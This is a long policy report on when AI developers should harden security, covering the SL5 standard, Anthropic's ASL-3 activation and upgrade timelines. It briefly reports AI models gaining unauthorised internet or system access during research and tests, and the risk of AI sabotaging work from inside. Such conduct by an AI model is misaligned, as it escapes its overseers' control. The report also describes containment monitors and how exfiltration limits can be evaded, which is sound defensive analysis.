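Suppose the early start costs $2 billion and a theft would do $200 billion of damage. If hardening lowers the chance of theft by 20 percentage points, the early start pays for itself as long as p is above 5 per cent. If it lowers the chance by only two points, p has to be above 50 per cent.

The argument from unequal costs is strong only if the security works, and RAND's experts were deeply divided about whether it does at the highest security levels. A very large loss (L) can also justify almost any expense, and nobody has a reliable way to estimate it. The argument is most convincing for measures that experts already agree on. RAND found overwhelming agreement on sound basic security infrastructure and confidential computing. A developer that starts on those now risks little even if its forecast is poor.

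A company also has reason to hesitate because hardening alone would slow it down while its rivals gain ground. Aschenbrenner and Ladish both call this a tragedy of the commons, in which each company acts in its own interest and all of them end up worse off. A common deadline set by government would put every American developer under the same burden, though it would not bind foreign ones.

Upgrading too late is worse than upgrading too early, which favours the earliest possible deadline, but even that deadline can still be too late because the work takes time. Thiergart wanted SL5 within one to two years, while the SL5 Task Force was aiming to make it available within three. Even if the Task Force met its target and developers adopted SL5 immediately, that would leave a gap of one to two years. A calendar alone does not provide a rule for handling the models a developer trains in the meantime.

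### Making the frontier wait

Harjas (2026), in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, argues that the United States should not let its developers build more capable models until they can withstand attacks by states. Developers often say that they must move fast to stay ahead of China, so that they can slow down later and work on safety. Harjas replies that a superhuman automated researcher would be the most valuable thing to steal, and that its theft would wipe out the lead just when developers needed it. In July 2026 the cybersecurity startup Hacktron broke into OpenAI by taking over two employee accounts. The breach does not show that Hacktron could have reached the model weights, but a state could put far more people and money into an attack.

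*The Leopold Model Analysis and Reactions*, an earlier response to Aschenbrenner, took a milder position. It opposed faster progress at the frontier and treated better security as one of the changes needed before going faster could make sense.

Harjas's rule requires security to come before more capable models but sets no date for either, whereas a schedule sets a date for security and lets model development continue in the meantime. If developers obeyed the rule, no new frontier model could open an exposure gap, although existing models would remain exposed. But if state-proof security were four years away, frontier development would stop for four years. A company that finished the security work in three years could resume training a year sooner, so its researchers would have a strong reason to help the security team.

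Like Karnofsky's if-then commitment, the rule holds back a dangerous model until its security is in place. Harjas in effect sets the threshold at today's frontier and requires protection against state attackers, so no one has to test whether the next model is dangerous.

Whether the wait would be worthwhile depends largely on how Chinese developers make progress. If they stay close mainly by taking American work, better security would slow them too, and the United States might keep much of its lead. Aschenbrenner thinks stolen methods are the most likely way for China to remain competitive. If Chinese developers can advance quickly by themselves, a four-year halt would use up a lead of one or two years and leave them in front. Aschenbrenner foresaw this choice between handing over the technology and losing the lead, and he wanted the security work to begin in 2024 to avoid it.

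Someone would also have to decide when development could resume. Even SL5 would not rule out a theft, so a rule that required certainty would keep development paused forever. Ladish's proposal to have government hackers attack the developers' systems is a more practical test. But officials would still have to judge how many failed attacks are enough, and companies would lose money every month the decision took.

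## The case for preparing early and activating later

Supporters of early preparation borrow from both of the other views. They would start the slow measures on a fixed schedule and activate the full security level only when a model's capabilities require it. In the earlier example of a 30-month upgrade, this cut the exposure gap from 26 months to two.

Supporters call the result "optionality", after the financial option, which gives its buyer the right but not the obligation to buy something later at a set price. A developer that prepares early pays now for buildings, chips and vetted staff. It can then move to the highest security within months of deciding to, and it doesn't have to work under the strictest rules before that. If no model ever requires those rules, the developer has lost only what it spent on preparing.

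### The SL5 Task Force

The SL5 Task Force has done the most detailed work on this plan. It began in March 2025 inside the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, with money from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. It had about 40 members when Thiergart described it that May. More than 100 people had taken part by the end of the year, according to the institute's *2025 Annual Report* (2026). The group has since become a separate organisation with Thiergart as chief executive, according to *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, a page from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers.

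*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets the targets that developers should be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to activate it within six months of deciding to. Developers therefore have to finish any work that takes longer than six months before they make that decision.

Other pages about the group give shorter times. The Institute for Security and Technology's project page, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, gives three to six months, and its staff biography, *Lisa Thiergart*, gives one to three. Neither page is dated. The project page is probably older than the standard, because it counts about 50 participants, half the number in the annual report. The biography lists a post at the institute that Thiergart no longer holds. The standard dates from March 2026, and Thiergart and colleagues' *About the SL5 Task Force and this standard*, updated on 4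 June 2026, still gives six months, so that is the current figure. If the shorter times came first, the group became more cautious as it worked out the details.

### What the standard requires

Version 0.1 of the standard is a draft with 43 controls. It covers only measures that developers must plan years ahead, because those who want the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029 have to start on them now. Later versions will add the many other controls that SL5 requires.

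The SL5 overlay is a set of additions to SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that many high-security organisations already use. The catalogue's controls often contain blanks. For example, one control tells an organisation to install double-doored entrances at locations of its own choosing, and the overlay specifies every entrance and exit of a protected area. A security team that already follows the catalogue can see at once what SL5 adds. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* independently recommends starting from a proven baseline in this way until a standard for AI data centres exists.

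The strictest rules protect "covered models", those that have passed a capability threshold set by the developer. The authors mainly have in mind a developer close to fully automating AI research.

All SL5 work takes place on an isolated network, which may join several sites through encrypted links. Within it, smaller "weight enclaves" hold the covered models and the machines that train, run or study them. Each enclave occupies a single site and has a hardware limit on outgoing data, like the one in RAND's SL4 benchmark. The limit works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs that must leave the enclave. Transfers that exceed the limit must travel on encrypted drives, which could make it impossible to train one model across several data centres. The authors would relax this rule if they could be sure that long-distance links were secure, but they don't know whether any such link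 can withstand an attack by a state, even with two encryption devices from different makers.

The rules for buildings come from ICD 705, the directive for rooms where American intelligence staff handle some of their most sensitive material. Protected areas have radio shielding and alarms. They have no wireless devices, and no windows unless a safety code requires them. A state can reconstruct information from the radio waves that computers give off, so machines with covered models also go into racks that weaken these emissions by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power. The company's own chief security officer or site manager certifies the building. The authors ask whether such self-certification offers meaningful assurance.

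AI chips take their work from a host computer, and an intruder who controls the host may be able to read the chip's memory. The standard requires chips that can block the host from reading their memory, encrypt what they send to one another, run only approved code and resist physical tampering. Nvidia's Blackwell chips don't meet the standard, because their memory protection depends on the computer's main processor and Nvidia doesn't claim to protect against physical attacks. Chip makers have to design these features before production, so a developer that waits for a dangerous model before asking for them will get them too late. It is uncertain whether suitable chips will arrive in time even for developers that ask now.

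Every job has one of five sensitivity levels. All staff complete a private version of the US government's security clearance form, and the company also interviews people at the top two levels and their references. Only people at the highest level may enter a protected area without an escort, and two of them must always be present. The authors consider this the closest a private company can get to government clearance, but they are unsure it is enough. They also have not yet settled how to screen foreign citizens to an equal standard, or whether privacy laws in California and Illinois would permit the monitoring.

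To secure their supply chains, developers must keep an inventory of suppliers, inspect parts for tampering and, where possible, buy from more than one maker. They must also screen outside data for poisoning and other attacks. New data stays in a separate area until software has checked it, and people review items the software flags. The authors concede that no existing method reliably detects a sophisticated attacker's work, and they ask developers to fund research that might produce one.

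These gaps limit how reliable the six-month figure is, because a developer can't activate chips that aren't for sale or screening methods that haven't been invented.

The draft has some authority because its contributors include Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer; Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's head of security; and Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director of the National Security Agency (NSA). But according to the acknowledgements, being listed doesn't imply agreement with everything in the document, and taking part didn't commit any company to building anything.

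### Nevo's national sprint

The Task Force relies on developers to build what it designs. In 2025 Nevo proposed that the US government lead the work instead, in a sprint of two to three years coordinated by the White House. Government research agencies would pay for tamper-resistant hardware and tools that find and remove software flaws, while other agencies would help companies screen their staff.

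Nevo's plan for data centres has three stages. Government departments would start with a feasibility study to find out which existing sites they could convert, what a new building would need and what legal powers they lacked. They would then build small prototypes that could run finished models but not train new ones from scratch. Engineers would use these to test equipment, train staff and solve design problems. Full-scale construction would come last and cost tens of billions of dollars. The government would own the finished sites and run them together with companies, as it does with the Energy Department's national laboratories. This order reduces the cost of early mistakes, because a design failure costs far less in a small prototype than in a full-scale site.

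Nevo argues that creating this option doesn't in itself slow AI progress, because nobody has to use a tool just because it exists. This holds for isolated networks and strict working rules, which would slow researchers most but stay off until activation. The argument is weaker for the preparations, because a security engineer who spends a year designing an SL5 site can't spend that year fixing a company's current weaknesses, and a developer that insists on more secure chips may have to wait longer for them.

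The federal government has taken up the part of the idea that concerns standards, but most of the money and time in Nevo's plan would go into construction. America's AI Action Plan calls for technical standards for high-security AI data centres. The agenda that NIST (2026) published for a July workshop lists talks on the SL5 standard, a RAND standard for SL3 and a framework from the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The SL5 group also presented AI705, its adaptation of the intelligence agencies' building rules. NIST then took comments until 25 September on a draft by Guo and Tomlinson (2026), *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, which compares AI data centres with older supercomputing centres and identifies the gaps in their security.

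### Whether anyone would use the option

An option has no value to a buyer who will never exercise it. Let K be the cost of preparing, q the chance that a model appears that needs SL5, and u the chance that its developer then activates it. Let A be the cost of activating SL5 and working under its rules. As before, r is the amount by which the security lowers the chance of theft, and L is the loss from a theft. Preparing is worth the cost if

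q × u × (r × L − A) > K.

In the earlier example, security lowers the chance of a $200 billion loss by 20 percentage points, saving $40 billion on average. If activation costs $10 billion and there is an even chance of needing it, preparation costing $2 billion pays for itself as long as the developer is at least 13 per cent likely to activate if needed. If preparation costs $10 billion, the threshold rises to 67 per cent. At $20 billion, preparation would not pay for itself even if the developer were certain to activate if needed, and Nevo expects full-scale sites alone to cost tens of billions. The example is invented, but it shows why a supporter of expensive preparation needs some assurance that developers will go through with activation.

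There are good reasons to doubt that they will. Nevo points out that a company bears only part of the harm from a theft. Public money can pay for the preparations, but the company still has to accept slower work after activation. The decision would also come at a bad time, because the main reason to activate SL5 is a model that can automate AI research, and having such a model is also when losing a week of research would set the company back most.

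Activation could also reduce a developer's sales. In 2025 Thiergart listed as an open question whether a company could keep running models at all under SL5. The standard allows a company to run them for its own staff, but customers could not use a covered model because the network has no outside connections. Thiergart and colleagues expect that by the time of activation, a frontier model will be worth more to its developer for research than for sale. If they are wrong, the company would have to choose between its main product and the security it has prepared. It would make that choice largely unsupervised, because under the standard it sets its own threshold and certifies its own buildings.

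Nevo replies that governments could require companies to adopt the tools or reward them for it, and that agencies could use the tools themselves on any models they receive. Preparation may also weaken resistance to such rules. According to an IFP essay on attacks against the AI development process, frontier developers have opposed requirements for higher security, often because the necessary tools and practices don't exist yet. Once they exist, that objection no longer applies, and lawmakers have specific measures to require. OpenAI's delay of Astra is also evidence that a developer will sometimes delay its best model to improve security, but that delay lasted weeks, and OpenAI could still sell the model afterwards.

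### Practising the change

Nobody has yet reached SL5, so the six-month activation time is an untested design target. Within that time, a developer would have to move its weights into the enclaves, get its software tested and approved, and transfer its researchers to protected offices. Thiergart thought it would be extremely hard to persuade leading engineers to move to data centres in the desert. The standard avoids this problem by allowing protected offices in cities such as San Francisco, but the developer must build them in advance. It must also vet enough people beforehand to staff every shift with two at the highest vetting level.

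Isolated working is especially hard to switch on. AI researchers are used to trying out a few lines of code, seeing what happens and changing them. They cannot do this inside a weight enclave, where all code must pass testing and be cryptographically signed before it runs. They can experiment more freely on the wider SL5 network, but it is also cut off from the internet. A developer that trains models across several sites might also have to redesign its training methods. If it discovers this after activation, its most important project may stop while engineers look for a solution, and managers will be under pressure to make exceptions.

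Supporters accept that developers need practice. Nevo's prototypes are partly for training staff, and the SL5 group is building mock data centres in coordination with frontier developers. According to MATS, the group also plans trials to measure how productive researchers are on isolated networks. The results should help show whether six months is realistic. A developer could also run one team under full SL5 rules for a few weeks each year and record what breaks.

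Nevo would add attacks to the rehearsals. Every quarter, the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA would try to get into strategically important AI systems, using unknown software flaws, physical break-ins and the passwords of real employees. Such tests could expose a weak defence while there is still time to replace it. But thorough rehearsals interrupt research, and a developer that rehearses often enough to be sure of a quick activation loses part of what it would save by waiting.

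Delaying activation also leaves research methods exposed. The SL5 standard covers research and software, but only once a developer activates the level. A state could spend the years of preparation collecting the techniques behind a future model and then have little need to steal the model itself. Developers therefore need to protect their methods sooner, as Aschenbrenner argued, even if they can put off the isolated network.

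The option may also come too late. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks that, on the default path, AI will likely reach the automated AI research threshold before anyone reaches SL5. The standard cites OpenAI's expectation that it will have automated researchers by 2028. That is also the earliest year in which the Task Force hopes to make SL5 possible, and activation could take another six months. Nevo's prototypes offer a partial fallback, since they could serve as "emergency" sites for a model whose need for protection becomes clear only after training. The developer could move the weights there and keep using the model, but could not train a successor from scratch there. It would also have to find and delete every copy left on its old systems, and the move would not help if someone had already stolen one.

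## What happened when Anthropic activated ASL-3 in 2025

No developer has yet activated SL5, but Anthropic has made a smaller upgrade in a similar way, preparing for many months and then applying the new level to one model. On 22 May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 Standard, which combines the ASL-3 Security Standard with safeguards against misuse by customers. This is the best-documented capability-triggered upgrade because Anthropic published the rule, the planned controls, the test results and an account of what it had built, so nearly all the evidence comes from the company itself.

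### Twenty months of preparation

When Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, it judged that Claude 2, its newest model, did not need ASL-3, but it saw a real risk that the next generation would. Anthropic was already preparing for the ASL-3 requirements, which it expected to be hard to meet and to start to matter within a year or two.

The trigger therefore came with a rough forecast that the deadline would fall between September 2024 and September 2025. Anthropic activated ASL-3 in the twentieth month, well inside that range. Its security team could plan as if it had a date, although the company could take longer if its models stayed below the threshold.

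In October 2024 Anthropic removed most of the specific measures from the standard and kept a general description of the protection it had to provide. This let the company adapt its defences as it learned more, but left outsiders with less to check. On the same day Anthropic published a non-binding list of the controls it planned. The list included temporary access to weights, decoy files, scans of all external software packages, lockouts for devices that lacked critical updates, and a council of executives to oversee security. Many of these controls were already in place by then, seven months before activation.

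The policy also gave Anthropic a reason to prepare before any model came near the weapons threshold. It set a checkpoint at models that could do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Anthropic aimed to meet the ASL-3 Security Standard, or come close, by the time its models reached that checkpoint.

Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in February 2025, was far enough below the weapons threshold to stay under the older ASL-2 rules. But it did somewhat better than earlier models on tasks related to biological weapons, and Anthropic expected later models to be near the threshold soon. After the launch, Anthropic decided to protect its next top model under ASL-3 whether or not tests showed the model needed it. The company wanted the protections ready before they were required, and it expected to need practice in running them.

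The last stage was rushed. Anthropic was still finalising its safeguards in May, according to Perrigo's TIME report, *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. Claude was bringing in more than $2 billion a year, and Anthropic could lose customers if unfinished safeguards delayed a new model. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told Perrigo that Anthropic did not want customers to feel any effect and was trying to be ready in advance.

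If Anthropic had needed ASL-3 security but lacked it, its policy would have allowed a temporary substitute that gave the same assurance, such as keeping the weights on a small isolated network. If no substitute was good enough, Anthropic would have had to delete the weights and stop training any model of equal or greater ability until the security was ready. The company thought deletion would rarely be necessary, but even the milder measures would have disrupted a launch.

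### A threshold that Anthropic could not rule out

Anthropic activated ASL-3 without having found that Opus 4 needed it. The threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic judged this by comparing what such people could do with the model to what they could do with the online resources of 2023, assuming they had money and up to a year. Its policy required it to treat a model as having crossed the threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it.

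Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) describes how the company reached its decision. Staff tested several versions of Opus 4 saved during training, including some without safety training, and used the highest score any of them achieved. One team wrote up the results and a second team criticised the report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the company's scaling policy, then made the decision.

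Opus 4 did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some weapons-related tests, including tasks about acquiring a virus. Several outside testers said its performance was qualitatively different from that of any model they had tried. Kaplan told Perrigo that in trials graded by biosecurity experts, the model helped novices significantly more than Google search or earlier models did.

These results were worrying, but they did not show whether the model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic called the activation precautionary and provisional. It ruled out the need for the next level, ASL-4, and released Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model, under ASL-2. If further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold, the company could return it to ASL-2.

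Being able to reverse these measures made it easier for Anthropic to act on uncertain evidence. If Opus 4 had turned out to be harmless, Anthropic could have relaxed its access rules and removed some filters. A company that builds a special data centre for a model that turns out to be harmless cannot recover its money as easily, so it may wait for stronger evidence before it starts building.

### The new security controls

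To limit misuse, Anthropic added filters that monitor a model's conversations and block help with biological weapons. It also introduced more than 100 security controls, meant to stop anyone from stealing the model and running it without those filters. The controls were designed around six kinds of attack: hacking employees' devices, tampering with suppliers' products, breaking into offices or coercing staff, attacking cloud services, turning limited access into wider access, and getting data out.

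One of the most important security measures is two-party authorization. Under this planned rule, an employee would need a colleague's approval to get temporary access to the weights. A hacker who takes over one employee's account should not be able to reach the weights without deceiving or compromising someone else.

The allowlist of approved software, also planned in 2024, stops simpler malicious programs, but an attacker who knows of a flaw in an approved program may still get in. The company required cryptographic signatures on all changes to sensitive code and extra reviews of some. It used Claude to help with routine reviews so the new rules would not slow engineers too much.

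In the standard, Anthropic had anticipated that 5 to 10 per cent of employees would work on security or closely related tasks. At activation, 5.2 per cent did.

Most of these controls were established practice at other security-conscious companies. Anthropic considered one more unusual, which was a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. The limits were still preliminary in May 2025, but setting them up had already forced the company to learn how data was leaving its systems, which made intrusions easier to detect. Anthropic also saw the limits as preparation for isolated networks, which it thought it might eventually need.

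Anthropic acknowledged that it still had to reduce the number of exceptions and bypasses to its controls, and it expected its first attempt to have faults. Outside auditors had reviewed an early design and suggested important improvements, which Anthropic did not describe. The standard required Anthropic to plan audits before activation, but not to complete one. Outsiders can therefore tell what kinds of controls Anthropic installed, but not how well they would stop a skilled thief.

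### A worked example of a limit on outgoing data

The figures in this example are invented, because Anthropic has published neither the size of its models nor its limits. Suppose that a model's weights take up 2 terabytes, or 2,000 gigabytes, and that the system lets out 1 gigabyte an hour. A thief who uses the whole allowance needs

2,000 gigabytes ÷ 1 gigabyte per hour = 2,000 hours,

or about 83 days. The defenders have nearly twelve weeks to notice the unusual traffic and cut it off. At 100 gigabytes an hour, the same theft takes 20 hours, so a thief could start on Saturday morning and finish before anyone came to work on Monday.

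The limit is useful only if the theft takes longer than the defenders need to detect it. A security team that usually finds an intruder within 30 days needs a limit below about 2.8 gigabytes an hour for a model of this size. A larger model allows a higher limit.

Legitimate traffic makes low limits hard to keep. At about four bytes of text per token, a limit of 1 gigabyte an hour allows 250 million tokens, and a busy site that serves customers may produce more. Its operator would then have to raise the limit or build a separate exit that lets through only ordinary answers.

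A thief might also cut the time to about 42 days by storing the weights less precisely, which would halve the size of the file. If ten sites hold copies, each with its own limit of 1 gigabyte an hour, a thief with access to all ten can take a different tenth of the full-size file from each and finish in about eight days. A limit on network traffic also doesn't stop someone from carrying out a drive that holds the weights.

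### The change of 14 May

Eight days before the activation, Anthropic amended the policy footnote that defined which insiders the ASL-3 Security Standard had to stop. In the March 2025 version, Anthropic had promised controls against "most insider risk" and excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The new footnote excluded all insiders working for a state, as well as anyone who had standing access to systems that process model weights or could request temporary access. Anthropic called this a minor revision.

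Anthropic argued that the dangers ASL-3 was meant to address did not justify protection against the relatively few employees who might be able to steal a model's weights. At the weapons threshold, it was worried about large numbers of users getting hold of a model without safeguards. It thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a method of questioning that reliably gets round a model's safeguards, than through theft, and that these employees would add little to the risk. ASL-3 security also applied to models that could do the work of an entry-level AI researcher. For these models, the company was mainly worried that AI systems would sabotage its work from inside, which does not require theft.

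The argument about weapons is reasonable if the thief keeps the model. But one employee can give many people an unguarded model by publishing or selling the weights, and people have reasons unrelated to weapons to steal a commercially valuable model. The argument about research is weaker still. Critics pointed out that a model able to do a junior researcher's work could speed up a less careful developer that stole it.

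They also doubted that a company could cleanly separate insiders from outside criminals. Criminals often break in by taking over an employee's account. If Anthropic could not stop an employee with access from stealing the weights, it might not be able to stop organised criminals, whom the standard still required it to stop, from using that employee's account to steal them. Two-party authorization partly answers this objection, since one account should not be enough to steal the weights. It also protects against some of the insiders the standard no longer covers, and Anthropic said it would keep improving its defences against the more sophisticated ones. Still, the change left ASL-3 narrower than RAND's SL3, which is meant to stop insiders with real access.

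The timing drew the sharpest criticism, because a company that can relax a standard eight days before it takes effect can meet almost any deadline. Critics suspected that Anthropic's security did not meet the old standard, since the company otherwise had little reason to change it at that point. No public evidence settles whether Anthropic met the old standard, fell short of it, or used temporary measures that its policy allowed. Critics were able to make this complaint because Anthropic published both versions of the text and its reasons for the change.

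Anthropic had already narrowed the standard's aims once. In its 2023 policy, it aimed to make theft expensive even for states, but by March 2025 it had excluded state programmes that specifically target the company, along with about ten non-state groups with the resources of a state.

The new footnote was also unclear. Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, pointed out that the standard still covered corporate espionage, while Amazon, Google and Microsoft ran Claude in their own data centres. An executive at one of these companies could order staff to take the weights from machines they could access. Clinton, Anthropic's deputy security chief, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections at its cloud partners too. According to Habryka, Clinton later added that the May change addressed the concern. Karnofsky, who by then worked at Anthropic,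 agreed that the policy did not cover this risk but doubted that such a company would attempt the theft.

Habryka objected that almost nobody would describe another company's executives as insiders. He estimated that Anthropic's reading excluded 2,000 or 3,000 people, whereas people asked about the policy had expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky did not believe that thousands of people at the partner companies had authorised access to the weights. Habryka answered that the footnote referred to access to the machines, which many more people have. Six months after the change, people inside and outside the company still disagreed about whom it excluded. Karnofsky promised to push for a clearer version and concluded that including so much detail in the policy had probably been a mistake.

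### Why the deadline held

Within Anthropic, the trigger worked as its supporters had hoped. In February 2026, the company credited the policy with making safeguards a condition of launching and training models. It also concluded that it had been able to introduce ASL-3 on its own and at reasonable cost.

Anthropic met the deadline because it did most of the preparation before the warning. It had been preparing for about 20 months when it activated ASL-3, less than three months after releasing Sonnet 3.7. Nobody outside the company knows how much of that time it needed. If the work took 12 months and Anthropic had started only when it released Sonnet 3.7, it would have had to delay Opus 4 by about nine months or release it without the full protections.

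Even so, Opus 4's weights may have lacked full ASL-3 protection for a time. Anthropic dated the activation to the launch, but the weights existed before then, since staff tested several versions during training. Anthropic gave no dates for the individual controls. Many of them were in place by October 2024, so any gap in protection may have been small, but there isn't enough public information to rule one out.

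The case is much weaker evidence about the upgrades that supporters of triggers and supporters of calendars disagree about. Anthropic needed no new kind of building or chip, and its target was more modest. When it activated ASL-3, the company told Perrigo that it was still vulnerable to attacks by states. Anthropic doubted that its experience would carry over to higher levels, citing RAND's findings on SL5.

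Anthropic also gave its engineers less information to prepare for ASL-4 than for ASL-3, which it had described in some detail 20 months before using it. In 2023 it promised to define the tests for ASL-4 before it trained a model that needed ASL-3, but in March 2025 it dropped the promise. It said that dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat groups, so it would instead review all its thresholds at each upgrade. When Opus 4 came out, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* criticised the company for releasing the model without meeting a requirement it had promised to meet.

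Under the policy in force that day, ASL-4 security was meant to protect weights from theft by states, but the policy listed no measures and set no date. A security team can start improving passwords and permissions with only that aim, but it can't order buildings or chips until someone has decided what they must do. Anthropic still had not defined most of the higher levels when it rewrote the policy in February 2026.

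## How long security upgrades take

Whether a developer can wait for a capability threshold before upgrading its security depends on how long the upgrade takes. Estimates range from a few weeks to five years, mainly because they describe very different upgrades. Only the shorter estimates are based on work that a company has finished.

### Where OpenAI and Anthropic start from

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below the third of RAND's five security levels. The newspaper cited two unnamed people familiar with the matter for the rating, according to Faisal, and Reuters could not verify the report. Anthropic objected that RAND did the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. OpenAI did not immediately respond to requests for comment.

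Reviewers without inside access may miss controls that a company keeps secret, or give it credit for controls that work badly. But others have reached conclusions similar to theirs. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully" at SL3. The newsletter article *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes the security of frontier AI companies in general as broadly equivalent to SL3. These observers may have relied on much of the same information, so their agreement is weaker evidence than separate audits would be.

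The best support for the rating is Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026). By Faisal's account, the report places sophisticated insiders and states using new chains of zero-days outside the scope of the company's current safeguards. Anthropic added that no frontier developer could yet stop such attackers. Since RAND's SL3 covers insiders, a company that excludes sophisticated insiders could well rank just below SL3.

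EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) notes that the rating describes each company as a whole. A developer may protect one model better than the rest, as OpenAI tried to do with Astra.

Outsiders also got into AI companies' systems in 2026. In July, researchers at Hacktron, a small Indian security startup, used Anthropic's Claude to break into OpenAI, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (Rao, 2026) reports that they did this as part of a bug-hunting programme. *Closing the AI Security Gap* also mentions a cluster of incidents at Anthropic, including a reported breach, and describes them as more worrying than a 2023 intrusion into OpenAI's internal messages. RAND's SL3 assumes a team of ten experienced attackers,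 and Hacktron needed only three people. But RAND's scale measures how well a company protects its weights, which it can guard better than its employees' accounts.

Both companies therefore need to move up at least one level before they can expect to stop leading state groups, and two to reach SL5. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) reports that Rosen named three things this would require: isolating systems from outside networks, controlling supply chains more tightly and restricting what employees can reach. A company can start restricting access within a month, but isolating systems and securing supply chains take much longer.

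### Changes that take weeks or months

OpenAI's work in the second half of 2026 shows how quickly a developer can change software and access rules when its most important project is on hold until the changes are made. In August it began moving research jobs into upgraded environments, starting with safety and alignment work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* describes the monitoring that OpenAI expanded at the same time. Detectors read a model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass possible problems to automated investigators, which examine what the model did and any available reasoning. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after a concern surfaces, and expects its staff to pause the affected work if the violation looks serious.

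The August controls did not solve the problem. Less than five weeks after announcing them, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. By 18 November, when it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI was running frontier training without live internet access and using its strongest models to test the containment continually. It had also introduced safety cases, which are written arguments, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough for its next use. It now requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

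The pause began 59 days before OpenAI published that account, so any change OpenAI started after the pause took less than two months. Some of the work probably started earlier in the summer. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks every research job in which a model is producing output, and can halt that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The models also stop if the system fails. OpenAI doesn't say when it started building the system, which had to connect to jobs across all its research infrastructure.

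Most of these measures are designed to contain AI systems and only partly protect against theft. Removing live internet access closes one route by which weights could leave, but stopping a model's output doesn't stop an intruder from copying its weights. A training system without live internet access may also still be connected to other company networks that are online, whereas an isolated network is not.

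Anthropic made some changes at a similar speed. On 30 July it reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. The models had reached the internet because an outside company's test environment was misconfigured. On 31 August Anthropic published *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which describes changes it had made over the previous month. It attributed the incidents partly to a failure of operational security, meaning the everyday handling of systems and permissions. A company can correct this kind of failure without new equipment.

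These are the most reliable durations available because the companies published dates for work they had already done. They suggest that a developer can respond to a threshold within months if it needs only tighter permissions, better monitoring or stricter test environments. But OpenAI's second pause shows that an upgrade isn't necessarily finished when engineers switch it on.

### Hardening a whole company

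Raising security everywhere in a company takes longer, because an attacker needs only one weak point. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public set of dated safety goals, includes one called "leveling up across the board". The company aims to complete a strong majority of a list of improvements to its defences against theft and sabotage by 1 July 2027. The goal already existed on 5 May 2026, so the work will take nearly 14 months at least. In October Anthropic added physical security at data centres and the security of the basic computing platform to the list, because it was building more of its own sites.

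That figure is a plan, and it covers most of the list. The closest completed example is ASL-3, which Anthropic activated 20 months after announcing the policy. Anthropic had installed many of the controls by the thirteenth month, so a company in a hurry might have finished sooner. But both cases suggest that broad hardening takes a year or more, even without new buildings.

Each improvement may be small, but it changes how somebody works. Before a company stops engineers from opening a database, it has to find every program that uses the database and give the engineers another way to do their jobs. Anthropic says that many of its roadmap goals need people in different departments to work together, and it hopes that public dates will push them to do so. Another roadmap goal is to keep central records of all critical AI development and have AI search them for signs of theft or disloyalty, which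 Anthropic wants to be close to achieving by 1 January 2027.

Staff vetting probably takes about a year, although the public roadmap has no date for it. The time depends on how many people need checks and how many investigators the company has. If 1,500 employees need detailed checks and investigators finish 30 a week, the first round takes 50 weeks, or 25 with twice as many investigators. A company can also shorten the queue by giving fewer people access to the model weights.

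Another way is to hire people with a long record of handling secrets. AI companies are recruiting from American intelligence agencies to defend themselves against foreign spies, and OpenAI has reportedly hired from the CIA (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). The chief executive of Strider, a company that tracks economic espionage by states, told reporters that large technology companies are now targets "in the same way" as countries. Former intelligence officers can set up a vetting programme faster than people who have never run one. They can't replace the hundreds of researchers who build the models, and those researchers also need vetting.

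Background checks also cover only a person's past. A foreign government may approach an employee a year after the check, or threaten one of their relatives abroad. A company learns whom it can trust with its most sensitive work partly by watching how people behave over time, and hiring more investigators won't speed that up.

### Buildings, chips and suppliers

The longest estimates are for protection against states. Ladish gave the longest of these in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, which was up to five years for SL5's research and development. Like SecurityWeek's figure for isolated networks, this estimate comes from RAND's work, and it is an expert guess about something nobody had done.

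Later figures are a little shorter or about the same. Nevo's government-led sprint would take two to three years. The SL5 Task Force's target of 2028 or 2029 falls three to five years after the group began work, and 2029 is also five years after RAND's 2024 report. This agreement is weak evidence because the Task Force uses RAND's definition of SL5 and many of the people involved know one another's estimates.

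Construction is the only part of an upgrade whose length has good measurements, but Epoch AI's range of just over a year to about 3.6 years is for ordinary sites. A shielded site also needs a design that meets intelligence agencies' building rules, and inspectors have to test the shielding before any secret work starts. Adding shielding to an existing building avoids some of the construction, but the company has to take the machines out of service during the work. Small sites, such as Nevo's prototypes, are faster to build.

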